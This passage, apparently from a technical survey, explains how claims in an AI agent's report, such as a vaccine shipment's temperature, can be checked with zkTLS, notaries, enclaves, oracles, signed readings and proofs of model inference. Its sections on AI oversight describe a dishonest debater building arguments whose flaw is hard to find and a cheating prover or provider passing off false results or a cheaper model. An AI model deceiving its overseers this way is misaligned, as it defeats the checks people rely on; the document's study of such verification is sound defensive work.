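In the third step, for example, if s_S is 3, s_P is 4 and s_V is 5, the server computes 3 × 9 = 27 times G, while the agent has 12 times G and the verifier has 15 times G. Real secrets are so large that nobody can work them out from the products.

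The protection comes from the order of events in step 6. The agent cannot make a valid tag for an altered page until it has given the verifier the original encrypted page.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, lists two other ways to get the same result. In the first, the verifier acts as a proxy, relaying the encrypted traffic between the agent and the website and keeping a copy. The agent holds the full keys, as in any session, but can't change what the verifier has already recorded. The agent later proves in zero knowledge that its keys belong to the handshake the verifier relayed. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) acknowledges that an attacker who controls the network between the verifier and the website could redirect the connection to a fake server.

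The other way is to run the whole session inside an enclave. *πCreds* (2026), a system for issuing credentials, does this so that one attestation can cover both fetching a page and running an AI model on it. The reader has to rely on the enclave's security instead of the verifier's honesty.

### Revealing part of a page

The agent's request may contain a password, and the carrier's page may list other customers. With zkTLS the agent can reveal some of the text and hide the rest, or prove only that a hidden number is below a limit. The verifier can be sure that the revealed text was in the session.

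This makes it possible to quote out of context. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a man with little money sends his bank's customer service a message containing the text "balance": $5000, then opens his sent messages in the same session. The bank's server has now sent him that text, and he can reveal only that part. A broker could likewise reveal "maximum 5.7 °C" from the row for another customer's box on the carrier's page.

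To prevent this, the agent has to prove where the text appears in the page's structure, for instance that the temperature is in the row with the clinic's shipment number. Zhang and colleagues call this context integrity. It works well for structured data, and they found ways to avoid proving that the agent parsed the whole page correctly. But someone who understands the site's format still has to decide which position is the right one.

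### Costs in 2026

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives times for fetching and proving a 2-kilobyte page with a 1-kilobyte request. TLSNotary ran the tests itself in May 2026, on a fast desktop computer with simulated connections.

| Connection | Joint handshake | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

The joint handshake is slow mainly because the user's device must first upload about 30 megabytes of cryptographic material. At 5 megabits per second, this takes around 52 seconds. An agent that consulted 50 such pages one after another over a cable connection would need about 12 minutes with joint handshakes, or 80 seconds through a proxy.

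Hiding data also takes time. In TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026), hiding a single byte of a 51-kilobyte page took about 3 seconds longer than revealing everything. If the agent reveals the whole page, it can hand over the key for that direction of traffic, and the size of the page hardly affects the time.

These figures may soon be out of date, since TLSNotary followed them with a Beta 1 release and new benchmarks in November 2026. A more serious limit is that, without support for TLS 1.3, the current version, the software needs websites that still accept TLS 1.2. PSE, the Ethereum Foundation team behind TLSNotary, listed that support as paused on a roadmap that still had proxy mode under review.

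Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency, was a prominent user of zkTLS but moved its payment checks to an enclave because the proofs were slow. The move cut the time for a check from about thirty seconds to under one. TLSNotary, which reports the move and admits that it isn't neutral, calls the speed gain "a real win" but would have preferred Peer to keep using zkTLS.

### Collusion between user and notary

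A zkTLS proof convinces only the verifier who took part in the session, because only that verifier knows it held back its share of the key until the right moment. If the clinic's computer is online when the agent opens the carrier's page, the clinic can be the verifier and doesn't have to trust anyone else about the session.

Usually the clinic will want to check the page later, or an insurer will want to check it too. In these cases, a third party called the notary takes the verifier's place. It signs a statement that it took part in a session with the named server, together with commitments to the data exchanged. Anyone can check this signature at any time. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) warns that such a statement is not a proof that needs no trust, because its reliability depends on the notary's honesty.

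If the broker and the notary work together, they can fabricate any page. The notary could release its share of the key early, letting the broker alter the carrier's reply. They could also invent the whole session without contacting the website, and the notary's signature would still be valid. A zero-knowledge proof based on that session would still verify, because it shows only that the revealed text matches the commitment.

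With a joint handshake, even a dishonest notary doesn't learn the page's contents unless the agent reveals them. The cryptography protects the user's privacy, but the clinic still has to trust the notary to be truthful about the session. People may wrongly assume from the "zk" in zkTLS that the cryptography guarantees both.

The clinic can lower the risk by asking for statements from several independent notaries, for example three out of five, so that the broker would have to corrupt three of them. *Collusion-Minimized TLS Attestation Protocol for Decentralized Applications* (Şen, Osmanoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses threshold signatures, which a minimum number of key holders must produce together. Other projects make notaries deposit money that they lose if someone shows that they cheated. A deposit deters fraud only if someone can discover it, and an invented session may leave no trace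 on the website.

*VET Your Agent* (2025) applies notarised sessions to AI agents so that the person who runs an agent can't invent replies from outside services. It assumes an "honest-but-curious" notary, which follows the protocol but may try to read the data. This assumption fails if the notary colludes with the agent's operator, and a company that runs agents and picks its own notary has an obvious opportunity to arrange this.

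### What the carrier's page can show

If the notary is honest, the clinic can prove only that the carrier's server sent a page giving a maximum of 5.7 °C for this shipment. That figure comes from hourly averages, which hide the 9.1 °C reading, but the proof would be the same if an employee had typed it in. The server can also show different visitors different pages, or change the figure an hour later.

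This is still useful in a dispute, because the carrier would have trouble denying that it published the figure. But if the carrier runs the agent itself, notarising the page adds little, since the carrier can put any number on the page before the agent opens it.

The clinic would do better if the page offered the logger's signed readings for download. The clinic could then check the logger's signatures directly, whether the file came from the carrier, the broker or anyone else.

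### Proving a condition on a value in a database

Some of the data that agents use is in private databases, and the owner may want to prove that a value meets a condition without revealing the value. Gopalakrishna's trading agent uses such a predicate proof to show that an order is below a limit. The proof depends on showing that a hidden number fits into a fixed number of binary digits.

This rules out negative numbers. Arithmetic inside commitments wraps around at a huge number, much as a clock does at twelve, so −11 becomes a number with more than 250 binary digits. A reading of 5.0 °C differs from either limit by 30 tenths of a degree, and 30 fits easily. In the simplest version, the prover commits to each binary digit separately, proves that each is 0 or 1, and shows that the digits, weighted by place value, add up to the committed number, here 30 = 16 + 8 + 4 + 2.

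Gopalakrishna measured this simple version for 32 digits at 749 milliseconds and 28.3 kilobytes. Bulletproofs, a proof system that compresses the same check, reduced this to 6.2 milliseconds and 608 bytes, with 1.0 millisecond to verify. These figures are for a single range statement, but the limit check he describes needs two, one for the value and one for its distance from the limit. A complete check may therefore take somewhat more time and space.

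One proof can cover several statements. A single proof of sixteen 64-digit statements takes 928 bytes, compared with 10,752 bytes for separate proofs. By the same formula, a single proof of all 576 differences in the shipment (two for each reading) would take 1,120 bytes if the prover used 8 digits for each difference and padded the total to 1,024 statements. The clinic would also need the 288 commitments, at 32 bytes each.

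An agent under an attacker's control might try to prove the wrong condition or reuse an old proof. In Gopalakrishna's system, a governance team signs every permitted condition, so the agent can't replace a limit of 8 °C with one of 50 °C. A gateway, the program that checks the proofs, issues a fresh random number for each request. The proof incorporates that number, the agents' identities and the action. In his tests, the gateway rejected valid proofs that were reused for a different order or a newer version of the rule. In the clinic's case, the carrier couldn't submit last week's proof for this week's box.

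### From the committed value to the system of record

A predicate proof doesn't show where the committed value came from. Gopalakrishna writes that it binds a statement to that value but "never to the system of record", meaning the database an organisation treats as authoritative.

He describes two ways to close this gap. In the one he prefers, the proving software runs beside the database, and the database also signs the commitment. The agent passes on the proof without holding the value, so it cannot change it.

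In the other version, the database gives the agent the value, with a signature over the data that opens the commitment, and the agent makes the proof. That agent sees the value, but other agents still don't. Gopalakrishna says this needs no change to the source system, but most databases don't sign their answers, so someone would have to add at least signing.

Neither arrangement works if the agent can bypass the gateway. Requiring proofs on one channel of a trading system achieves nothing if another channel accepts orders without them, so the system must refuse every order without a valid proof.

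### Tying an enclave's attestation to the proof

A distant clinic still can't tell which program read the database and made the commitment. An enclave can attest to this, but sending the attestation alongside the proof isn't enough, because the carrier could attach a genuine attestation from one run to a proof from another.

Gopalakrishna's construction ties the two together in both directions. The enclave reads the value, makes the commitment C, and asks for an attestation that includes

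SHA384(C ∥ condition ∥ version ∥ nonce ∥ action).

The nonce is the gateway's random number. This hash ties the attestation to one commitment and one request. In a proof with several rounds, the verifier sends a random challenge that the prover could not have predicted. A single-message proof replaces that challenge with a hash of everything that came before. The enclave ties the proof to the attestation by including the attestation in that hash. Swapping in another attestation changes the challenge, so the proof fails.

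The gateway checks the attestation's signature, compares the program's hash with the one the governance team approved, and checks the nonce. It then recomputes the hash above, verifies the proof and logs the result.

Gopalakrishna has tested this only against a mock authority that signs imitation attestations with a key anyone can derive. The tests show that the steps work together and that the gateway rejects mismatched parts. He says they establish no security property, because an attacker could sign the same imitations. He hasn't yet measured the overhead on real hardware, where the attestation would be several kilobytes long, much larger than the proof. Each software update would also change the program's hash, so someone would have to approve the new hash.

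The enclave's input needs protection as well. Amazon's Nitro enclaves, for instance, have no network connection and get all their data through the host computer, which the carrier may control. Gopalakrishna proposes running the TLS session with the database inside the enclave, so that the host relays only encrypted traffic. The enclave's list of trusted certificate issuers must be part of the approved program, or the host could connect the enclave to a fake database. He specifies this requirement but has not measured a system that meets it.

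Even if all of this worked on real hardware, the clinic would learn only that an approved program had read a value from the carrier's database, and that value could still be an hourly average.

### How blockchains take in outside data

Blockchain developers have worked on this problem for longer because their programs have no direct access to the outside world. A smart contract is a program that many computers run in parallel, and they must all get the same result. Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026) explain in *Cognitive oracles* that contracts can't read outside data directly because the computers might get different answers and disagree about the state of the network. An oracle has to put the data on the blockchain first. A contract can't take part in a TLS session either, so with zkTLS it can only check the notary's signature.

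Many applications therefore combine several sources, often by taking the middle value. If five oracles report a price as 100, 101, 100, 102 and 180, the contract uses 101, and the one wrong report does no harm. This works for a widely traded currency because it is priced independently in many markets. A vaccine box may have only one logger, so if five oracles all read the carrier's page, they would all return the same 5.7 °C, and their agreement would add no evidence about the vials' actual temperature.

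Other designs keep a record of each oracle's reliability, or make oracles deposit money that they can lose. Some accept a claim unless someone disputes it, and leave disputes to a jury. Esposito and colleagues propose a jury for carbon credits. A landowner submits a signed satellite image of a forest, an image classifier compares it with earlier ones, and a cryptographic proof shows that the classifier ran correctly. If the landowner thinks the classifier has mistaken winter for deforestation, jurors review the case. They can judge what the image shows, which a signature check cannot do. But each dispute costs money, and Esposito and colleagues conclude that the system pays for itself only if disputes are rare.

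Authenticated data can still be misleading. Compound, a lending service built from smart contracts, used prices signed by the exchange Coinbase, including the price of DAI, a digital currency designed to stay at one dollar. On 26 November 2020, DAI briefly traded at about $1.30 on Coinbase while it was much closer to a dollar elsewhere, and Compound's contracts accepted the higher price.

When the price of DAI on Coinbase reached $1.30, borrowers who owed DAI appeared to owe almost a third more. For example, a borrower might have put up $100 of collateral and been allowed to owe at most $75 against it. A debt of 60 DAI was within that limit at $1 each, but at $1.30 it came to $78. The contracts then let other users repay part of such debts and take the collateral at a discount. Press reports put the total liquidated at around $90 million. Coinbase's signature was genuine and people had traded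 at that price, so checking the data's origin more carefully would not have helped. Using the median price from several exchanges might have helped, as long as most of them had stayed near $1.

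## Why a proof depends on whoever signs the facts

Compound's contracts would have received the same signed price of $1.30 if DAI had risen on every exchange. Like Ferrando's monitors, a verifier that works only from data cannot distinguish two situations that produce the same data, even with stronger cryptography.

### Two worlds with the same data

The vaccine box could make two different trips on which the logger signs the same 288 records. On one, the vials stay at 5 °C and the logger records 5.0 throughout. On the other, the vials warm to 12 °C while an ice pack keeps the logger at 5.0. A clinic that decides from these records alone has to make the same decision in both cases, so it risks giving patients spoiled vaccine if it accepts the vials and throwing away good vaccine if it rejects them.

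Deciding at random doesn't help. If the clinic accepts such records with probability p, it rejects good vaccine with probability 1 − p and accepts spoiled vaccine with probability p. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more.

This matters even when the records are not identical. An ice pack might make the readings slightly steadier, for example. Let δ be the largest difference, across all tests, between the probabilities that a test flags the records in the two worlds. Any test's two error rates then add up to at least 1 − δ, so with δ = 0.1 they add up to at least 0.9.

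A zero-knowledge proof that the readings are in range can't improve on this. The carrier could make the same proof from the same records in both worlds, and the clinic would see less than if it had the records.

The argument assumes that the clinic has no other source of information, that both trips could produce these records, and that the verdict must be yes or no. A verdict of "unknown" would be correct for both trips, but the clinic would still have to decide what to do with the vaccine.

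The argument also does not imply that the two worlds are equally likely. Suppose that among 1,000 shipments with perfect records, the vials got warm in three. A clinic that accepts all 1,000 is wrong three times, and it may find that tolerable. Signatures improve these odds by making forged records rare.

### Telling the worlds apart

The clinic's random number at dispatch shows that the carrier didn't record the whole trip a month earlier. But the logger could still have been placed next to an ice pack, because it can sign the random number wherever it sits.

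A challenge provides evidence about the vials only if the response depends on them. For instance, the clinic could switch on a small heater among the vials at random moments. A logger beside them would record a slight temperature rise a few minutes later, unlike one in another box. But a carrier who noticed the heater coming on could still warm the other logger to match.

An independent observation, such as a reading from a second probe or the clinic's own thermometer, also helps if it would differ between the two worlds. Each such observation distinguishes some pairs of worlds, but the argument still applies to the pairs that no observation distinguishes.

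### Computations that consult an oracle

Sometimes the verifier could check the facts directly, but only by learning a secret. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of a company whose AI has designed a drug molecule. A possible partner wants evidence that the molecule has the claimed properties. Checking them requires a laboratory test, but if the partner had a sample to test, it could also work out the molecule's structure, which is the company's trade secret.

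They treat any outside measurement or judgement as a function f, the oracle. A program can send it a question q and get back the answer f(q), but can't see how f works. The AI system is the prover. It publishes a conclusion x and holds confidential data w, the witness. A public program D checks the conclusion, asking the oracle questions as it runs, and the prover claims that

there is a w for which D^f(x, w) = 1.

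The superscript means D can query f, and the 1 means D accepts. In the drug example, x is the list of claimed properties, w is the molecule's structure, and f is the laboratory. The prover and the verifier can both query f.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already shown that checking such a claim can't always be done with much less computation than running D. A single wrong answer from the oracle can change the outcome, and a verifier that makes far fewer oracle queries than D will probably miss it. Chiesa and colleagues therefore drop the speed requirement and ask only whether the verifier can check the claim without learning w.

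They also settle for a weaker kind of privacy, called witness hiding. The verifier may learn something about w, but not enough to recover it or find another witness for the same claim. Even witness hiding is impossible for some computations.

### The table and the cheating prover

The proof uses a table with 2^m rows and m columns. Each row has a label of m binary digits. Every entry is a random 0 or 1, and to read one, anyone must send the oracle the row's label and the column number. The prover claims some row contains only zeros, and that row's label is the witness. In the drug example, each row is a molecule, each column is a test, and 0 means the molecule passed.

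With m = 3 the table has eight rows:

| Row label | Real entries | Entries the cheating prover uses |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 001 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 010 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 011 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 100 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 101 | 0 1 1 | **0 0 0** |
| 110 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 111 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |

Each row has a 1/8 chance of being all zeros, so the chance that no row is all zeros is (7/8)^8, or about 0.34. None of the real rows here is all zeros, and the claim is false.

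The cheating prover picks a row at random, here 101, and runs the honest prover's program with that label as the witness. Whenever the program queries the oracle about row 101, the cheating prover returns 0, and it forwards all other queries to the real oracle. The program then produces exactly the messages that an honest prover would send if row 101 were all zeros.

The verifier has to reject here, but it would have to accept if row 101 were all zeros. It gets the same messages in both cases, and the oracle's answers differ only for row 101, so the verifier can get both cases right only by querying that row.

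With three binary digits, the verifier can read all 24 entries. With m = 100 digits, there are about 10^30 rows, and a verifier that tried a trillion of them would have less than a one in 10^18 chance of finding the right one. It can ask about the right row only if the prover's messages reveal the label. An honest prover sends the same messages, so it reveals the witness too.

Chiesa and colleagues express this as a trade-off between three kinds of failure:

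α + β + ε ≥ (1 − 2^−m)^(2^m)

Here α is the chance that the verifier rejects an honest prover, and β is the chance that it accepts a cheating one. The last term, ε, is the chance that someone who saw everything the verifier saw can produce a valid witness. For large m, the right-hand side is about 0.37. If α and β are each 1%, the secret leaks with probability at least about 0.35.

This is the two-worlds argument applied to a verifier that is allowed to look. The verifier could tell the two worlds apart by looking in the right place, but the location is kept secret from it.

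### What the theorem leaves open

A zero-knowledge proof would also hide the witness, so the theorem rules out any zero-knowledge method that works for every computation with an oracle. Zero-knowledge methods may still exist for particular computations. For example, the proof that committed temperatures lie in a range uses no oracle.

The theorem doesn't cover thermometers either, because the oracle in its proof gives independent random answers, whereas the temperature at 10:10 is usually close to the temperature at 10:00. The clinic also knows in advance that it will ask the logger for readings 1 to 288, so its questions reveal nothing.

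A deeper difference is that the theorem's oracle f is never wrong, because a claim counts as "true" if it holds for the answers f gives. If f is a logger beside an ice pack, its reading of 5.0 °C is correct by definition. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the clinic's main worry, that the logger's reading may not match the temperature of the vials.

### Making the signatures part of the witness

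The difficulty with the table is that the verifier can check an answer only by asking the question again. A signature removes that need. Suppose the oracle returns its answer a together with

σ = Sign(sk, (q, a)),

where sk is its secret key. Anyone with the matching public key, vk, can now check that the oracle gave this answer to this question.

The prover could run D and hand over every question, answer and signature. The verifier would then be able to check everything, but the questions would contain the molecule's structure. In the construction by Chiesa and colleagues, the prover keeps this record to itself and proves in zero knowledge that it holds a w and a record (q_1, a_1, σ_1), …, (q_k, a_k, σ_k) such that

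- D, run on x and w, asks q_1 to q_k, receives a_1 to a_k, and accepts; and
- Verify(vk, (q_i, a_i), σ_i) = 1 for every i.

Neither condition involves f, so checking them is an ordinary computation, which cryptographers have long known how to prove in zero knowledge. A false claim could be accepted only if the prover's record contained a wrong answer with a valid signature, which would mean someone had forged a signature. The construction works for every program D and needs only a secure hash function.

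The proofs about edited photographs follow the same pattern, with the camera's signature in the witness. For the shipment, q would consist of the logger's serial number, the trip and the reading number, and a would be the temperature.

Chiesa and colleagues kept their construction simple to show that such a proof is possible. A cheating prover may go undetected in one session with a probability of about 3/4, so the parties repeat it. Doing so 128 times lowers the chance to about one in 10^16 but takes 257 rounds. The researchers expect modern proof systems to be much more efficient.

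Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, independently used signed answers for a different purpose. They wanted short proofs that the prover can extend as it works and that anyone can check later without contacting the prover or the oracle. An agent following the vaccine box could update its proof after each reading without keeping the earlier steps. They note that if a database changes, the question can include a version number. Otherwise a carrier could reuse a signed "5.7 °C" from last week's version of a page.

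Signatures remove the need to ask the oracle, but they require trusting the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the key safe. The signer, here the laboratory, also sees the questions, so it learns the molecule's structure and must keep it private. This may suit a drug company, which would share its secret with one laboratory instead of every possible partner.

Hiding the record makes a dishonest signer harder to catch. A pharmacist who saw 288 readings of exactly 5.0 °C might suspect someone had invented them. A clinic that receives only a valid proof never sees the pattern. The public program D could include a test for suspiciously steady readings, but someone would have to think of it beforehand.

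### Debate and spot checks

Chiesa and colleagues compare signatures with two other ways to check a long computation efficiently. Neither needs a signer, but neither solves the privacy problem in general.

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. If one claims that all 288 readings were in range, the other can reply that reading 170 was 9.1 °C, and the clinic only has to check that one reading on the logger.

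Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that the conditions for this will hold in practice. The two systems need equal abilities, and one of them has to be truthful. A dishonest debater may also construct an argument whose flaw is very hard to find, even for an opponent who is sure there is one. The shipment has a simpler problem. If both debaters rely on the same logger and it sits beside an ice pack, the honest one has no basis for disputing its readings.

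Debate doesn't protect secrets either. If both systems know the molecule's structure, the dishonest one can reveal it. If only the prover knows it, the verifier could run the honest opponent's program itself, as long as that program runs in a reasonable time. The debate then becomes an exchange between one prover and one verifier, and the impossibility theorem applies.

Chen and colleagues use a single prover and study computations that tolerate some wrong answers. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. (This ε is unrelated to the one in the table argument.) To get a false result accepted, a prover must falsify more than that fraction of the answers, and spot checks will probably find a false answer. If 10% of the answers are false, 44 random checks miss them all with probability 0.9^44, or about 1%. The prover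 must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check.

The claim that every reading lay between 2 and 8 °C isn't robust, because one reading can make it false. If the clinic checked 44 of the 288 readings at random, it would miss the 9.1 °C reading 85% of the time. A claim about the median temperature would be robust, but the clinic couldn't use it to find out whether the vaccine ever got too warm.

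Robustness makes more sense when the oracle is a person. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes, so a result that depends on a single human answer means little. They propose rephrasing the question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) has since made their protocols for robust computations more efficient.

Some oracles have a strong mathematical structure. For example, a database can be extended into a low-degree polynomial, so that any change to the data alters most of the polynomial's values. The verifier then needs to query only one random point. But the source has to answer queries about the extended version, so it must cooperate, as it would for signatures.

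Spot checks have another drawback if the public does the checking. In Goldwasser and Kalai's scheme for robust computations, the verifier needs a secret key, which hides which answers it will check. They prove that, without signatures, no scheme can in general let everyone check a short proof by a fixed public procedure with few queries and short public settings. A cheating prover who knows which answers will be checked can falsify the others.

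### Several signers

A clinic that doesn't want to rely on one signer can ask several and go with the majority. Suppose five signers each report whether the box stayed in range, and each is wrong 2% of the time. The majority is wrong when at least three of them are. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008,

or 0.008%. That is about one shipment in 13,000.

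Suppose that in 1% of shipments a shared fault makes all five signers wrong at once, for example because they are loggers from the same badly calibrated batch or people reading the same web page. The majority is then wrong about 1% of the time, roughly 130 times as often as before. With 101 signers exposed to the same fault, the error rate would still be about 1%.

Testing the signers on the same shipments would reveal this, but testing them one by one wouldn't, because each could be wrong 2% of the time in either case. Two signers with independent errors should both be wrong on about four of 10,000 test shipments. With the shared fault, they should both be wrong on about 100.

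The clinic could require a unanimous report. If the signers' errors were independent, all five would be wrong together only about three times in a billion. But the signers would disagree on 9.6% of shipments, leaving the clinic without a verdict. Requiring unanimity also wouldn't catch the shared fault, because it makes all five signers give the same wrong answer.

These rates describe accidental failures. An attacker can steal three signers' keys, and needs to break into only one server if a single company stores them all there.

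### The dispute over proofs about physical systems

AI safety researchers also disagree about how much can be proved about the physical world. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using secure hardware to control dangerous machines and to refuse any action that lacks a proof that it complies with a formal rule. They call this a provable contract. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not run without a proof of safety.

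Proofs are appealing largely because they can be very hard to find but easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker that takes only about 300 lines of code. An AI system could search for the proof, and people would need to trust only the checker and the rule, not the AI.

A clinic could use the same idea for a medicine cabinet that unlocks only when it receives a proof that all 288 signed readings were in range. If one reading was 9.1 °C, the cabinet would stay locked no matter what the agent wrote in its report. But if the logger had sat beside an ice pack and recorded safe temperatures while the vaccine got too warm, the cabinet would unlock even though the vaccine was spoiled.

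Tegmark and Omohundro argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. Computers have a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a sufficiently capable attacker may find it. This argument is convincing for a machine whose states someone can describe completely. For the vaccine box, someone first has to decide what the description includes, and a proof can't account for an ice pack left out of the description.

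They list "provably valid sensors" as an open research problem because an attacker might hack a single camera and alter its video. They suggest comparing several sensors and call for a formal way to measure and increase reliability. John von Neumann's work on building reliable systems from unreliable parts assumed random failures, and they want to extend it to deliberate attacks. Their hardware would erase its keys when it detects tampering, though they concede that an attacker could exploit this to disable a device.

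They make a stronger claim elsewhere about AI hardware that runs only where its built-in GPS receiver reports a permitted location, which they say "could provably guarantee non-proliferation". A proof could show that the chip stops when the receiver reports a forbidden location, but not that the reported location is correct, and a nearby transmitter can make the receiver report a false one.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Its example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool to show that bugs would not cause the landing software to fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or even about what a faulty transistor might do to the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes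 about 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate from roughly 50% to 40%.

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a physical machine matches the one in the proof. The wiring might differ from the design, or someone might have added a back door. He concludes that guarantees about physical machines would need continual, intensive inspection, which few companies would welcome and which would create its own security risks. The clinic has the same problem with its logger, because a certificate identifies the key inside the case but doesn't rule out that someone has rewired the probe.

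Some of his objections concern much harder problems than the box of vaccine. He argues that to prove a new DNA sequence is harmless, scientists would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

A reader's comment on Dickson's post accepts some of his criticism of the boldest claims but says he attacks a version of the proposals that few people hold. Advocates have also suggested narrower goals, such as a DNA machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. This is a fair reply on complexity, because checking a DNA order against a list of pathogens doesn't require simulating a body. But it doesn't establish that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

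The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Tegmark and Omohundro expect it to automate the writing of verified software, and note that researchers had wrongly expected GPT-4's abilities to be decades away. Dickson accepts that AI will get better at finding proofs, but he thinks the harder work is modelling the world and measuring its current state, and he saw little sign of a similar leap there.

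*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. For most devices, this seems much less likely than an ordinary omission from the model.

Others take a position between the two. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification as one method among several but thinks many papers claim too much for it. Tegmark himself, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, describes a modest success in which his group extracted a program for adding numbers from a neural network and proved that the program works for all numbers, not just those in the training data. He also argues there that the law should ban highly capable AI that lacks at least "quantitative safety bounds".

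Such a bound could be a limit on the probability of harm, which is a more realistic aim than certainty for physical systems. Dickson objects that an estimated 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen is far less useful than a guarantee that it won't happen. For a vaccine clinic, a 1% chance of error might be acceptable. But a proof can only combine error rates that someone supplies, and the clinic would have to measure the rate of shared logger faults by testing real loggers.

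## Proving that a particular model computed the output

An AI model computes its output from its input by arithmetic alone, with no sensor or human judgement involved, so a proof can cover the whole step. In the vaccine example, a proof of inference could show that the agent's sentence came from the model the broker advertised, which the clinic can't tell from the text. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a proof system of that name, lists other things a provider could hide: storing the model less precisely than promised, cutting the answer short, or interfering with the random choices that go into it.

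### The statement and the commitment

A language model consists of a program, called the architecture, and billions of learned numbers, the weights. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let F be the program, W the weights, x the input tokens and y the output tokens. The provider publishes a commitment C_W to the weights once. With each reply, it proves that it knows weights W and a random number s for which

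C_W = Commit(W; s) and y = F(W, x).

The verifier knows F, C_W, x and y, while W and s are the witness. For the shipment, x contains the 288 readings and the instruction to report on them, and y is the agent's sentence.

The commitment is often a tree of hashes. The provider encodes the weights with some redundancy, cuts the result into pieces and hashes each piece. It then hashes the hashes in pairs until one short value is left. To show later that a piece belongs to the commitment, the provider reveals the piece and the few hashes needed to recompute that value.

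A commitment fixes the weights but does not establish whose they are. A broker that supplies its own C_W can commit to a cheap model and then produce a valid proof for every reply. Solberg therefore requires a registry, independent of the server, to publish C_W when the model is released. If the weights are public, anyone can check the registry by recomputing the commitment.

F must also include the rule for choosing tokens. At each step, the network gives every possible next token a score. Under greedy decoding, the program takes the token with the highest score. Chat services usually sample instead, drawing a token at random but favouring those with high scores. The program then adds the token to the text and runs the network again. The prover can avoid repeating all these runs by putting the prompt and the finished reply through the network in a single pass, which gives the scores at every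 position. It then shows that each token of the reply follows the rule.

### Turning the network into integer arithmetic

Networks normally run on floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Because the computer rounds after every step, the order of additions can change the result. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 1000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000.8 rounds to 1001. A graphics processor (GPU) can add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling, so the same prompt doesn't always produce exactly the same scores.

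A proof needs a function with exactly one correct output for each input, so the usual approach is to replace the network with an integer version that specifies every rounding step. For example, a weight of 0.37 becomes 47 in units of 1/128, and an input of 1.9 becomes 122 in units of 1/64. Their product is 5734 in units of 1/8192, or about 0.700, where the exact answer is 0.703. In Sable, the weights and the inputs to matrix products must be whole numbers from −127 to 127.

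These products quickly grow large, so the integer network repeatedly divides by powers of two and rounds. The prover can use a remainder to prove each rounded division, as when converting a photograph to grey. To divide 50 by 8 and round down, the prover shows that 50 = 8q + s with s between 0 and 7, which gives q = 6 and s = 2.

But proof systems calculate modulo a prime number p, so large numbers wrap around. If p is 97, a cheating prover could claim that q = 18 and s = 3, because 8 × 18 + 3 = 147, which equals 50 modulo 97. To prevent this, the proof must also show that q is at most 11. Then 8q + s can't exceed 95, and nothing wraps. Sable's prime is 2,130,706,433, which makes the arithmetic fast but is small for a language model, so Solberg has to attach such bounds throughout the network.

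### A random check on a matrix product

Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, typically a matrix of intermediate values by a matrix of weights. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a product without repeating the multiplication. Take

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8] and C = [19 22; 43 50],

where a semicolon starts a new row. The prover claims that C = AB. The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (1, 2), and compares A(Br) with Cr:

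- Br = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23), so A(Br) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143).
- Cr = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143).

They match. If the prover had changed the last entry of C from 50 to 51, the second number in Cr would have been 43 + 102 = 145, exposing the error.

The check saves no work for matrices this small, but it does for large ones. Multiplying two 5,000-by-5,000 matrices the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications, while the check takes 75 million. A wrong product passes only if the errors cancel. If the verifier draws the entries of r at random from all p possible values, the chance of that is at most 1/p, or less than one in two billion for Sable's prime.

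The prover must not know r before it fixes C. If it knew that r would be (1, 2), it could change the bottom row of C to 45 and 49. That row is wrong, but 45 + 2 × 49 is still 143.

### How the sumcheck protocol extends the idea

The verifier still needs all three matrices for this check, but in a real proof, B contains the secret weights, and A and C are too large to send. The sumcheck protocol reduces a claim about a matrix product to claims about single numbers, which the prover can open from its commitments.

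The method treats neighbouring entries as points on a straight line and continues the line. The rows of A are (1, 2) at position 0 and (3, 4) at position 1, so position 2 gives (5, 6). The columns of B are (5, 7) and (6, 8), so position 3 gives (8, 10). Doing both to C gives (67, 78) for the row at position 2, and then 100 at column position 3. If C = AB, this number must equal the product of the other two results:

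5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100.

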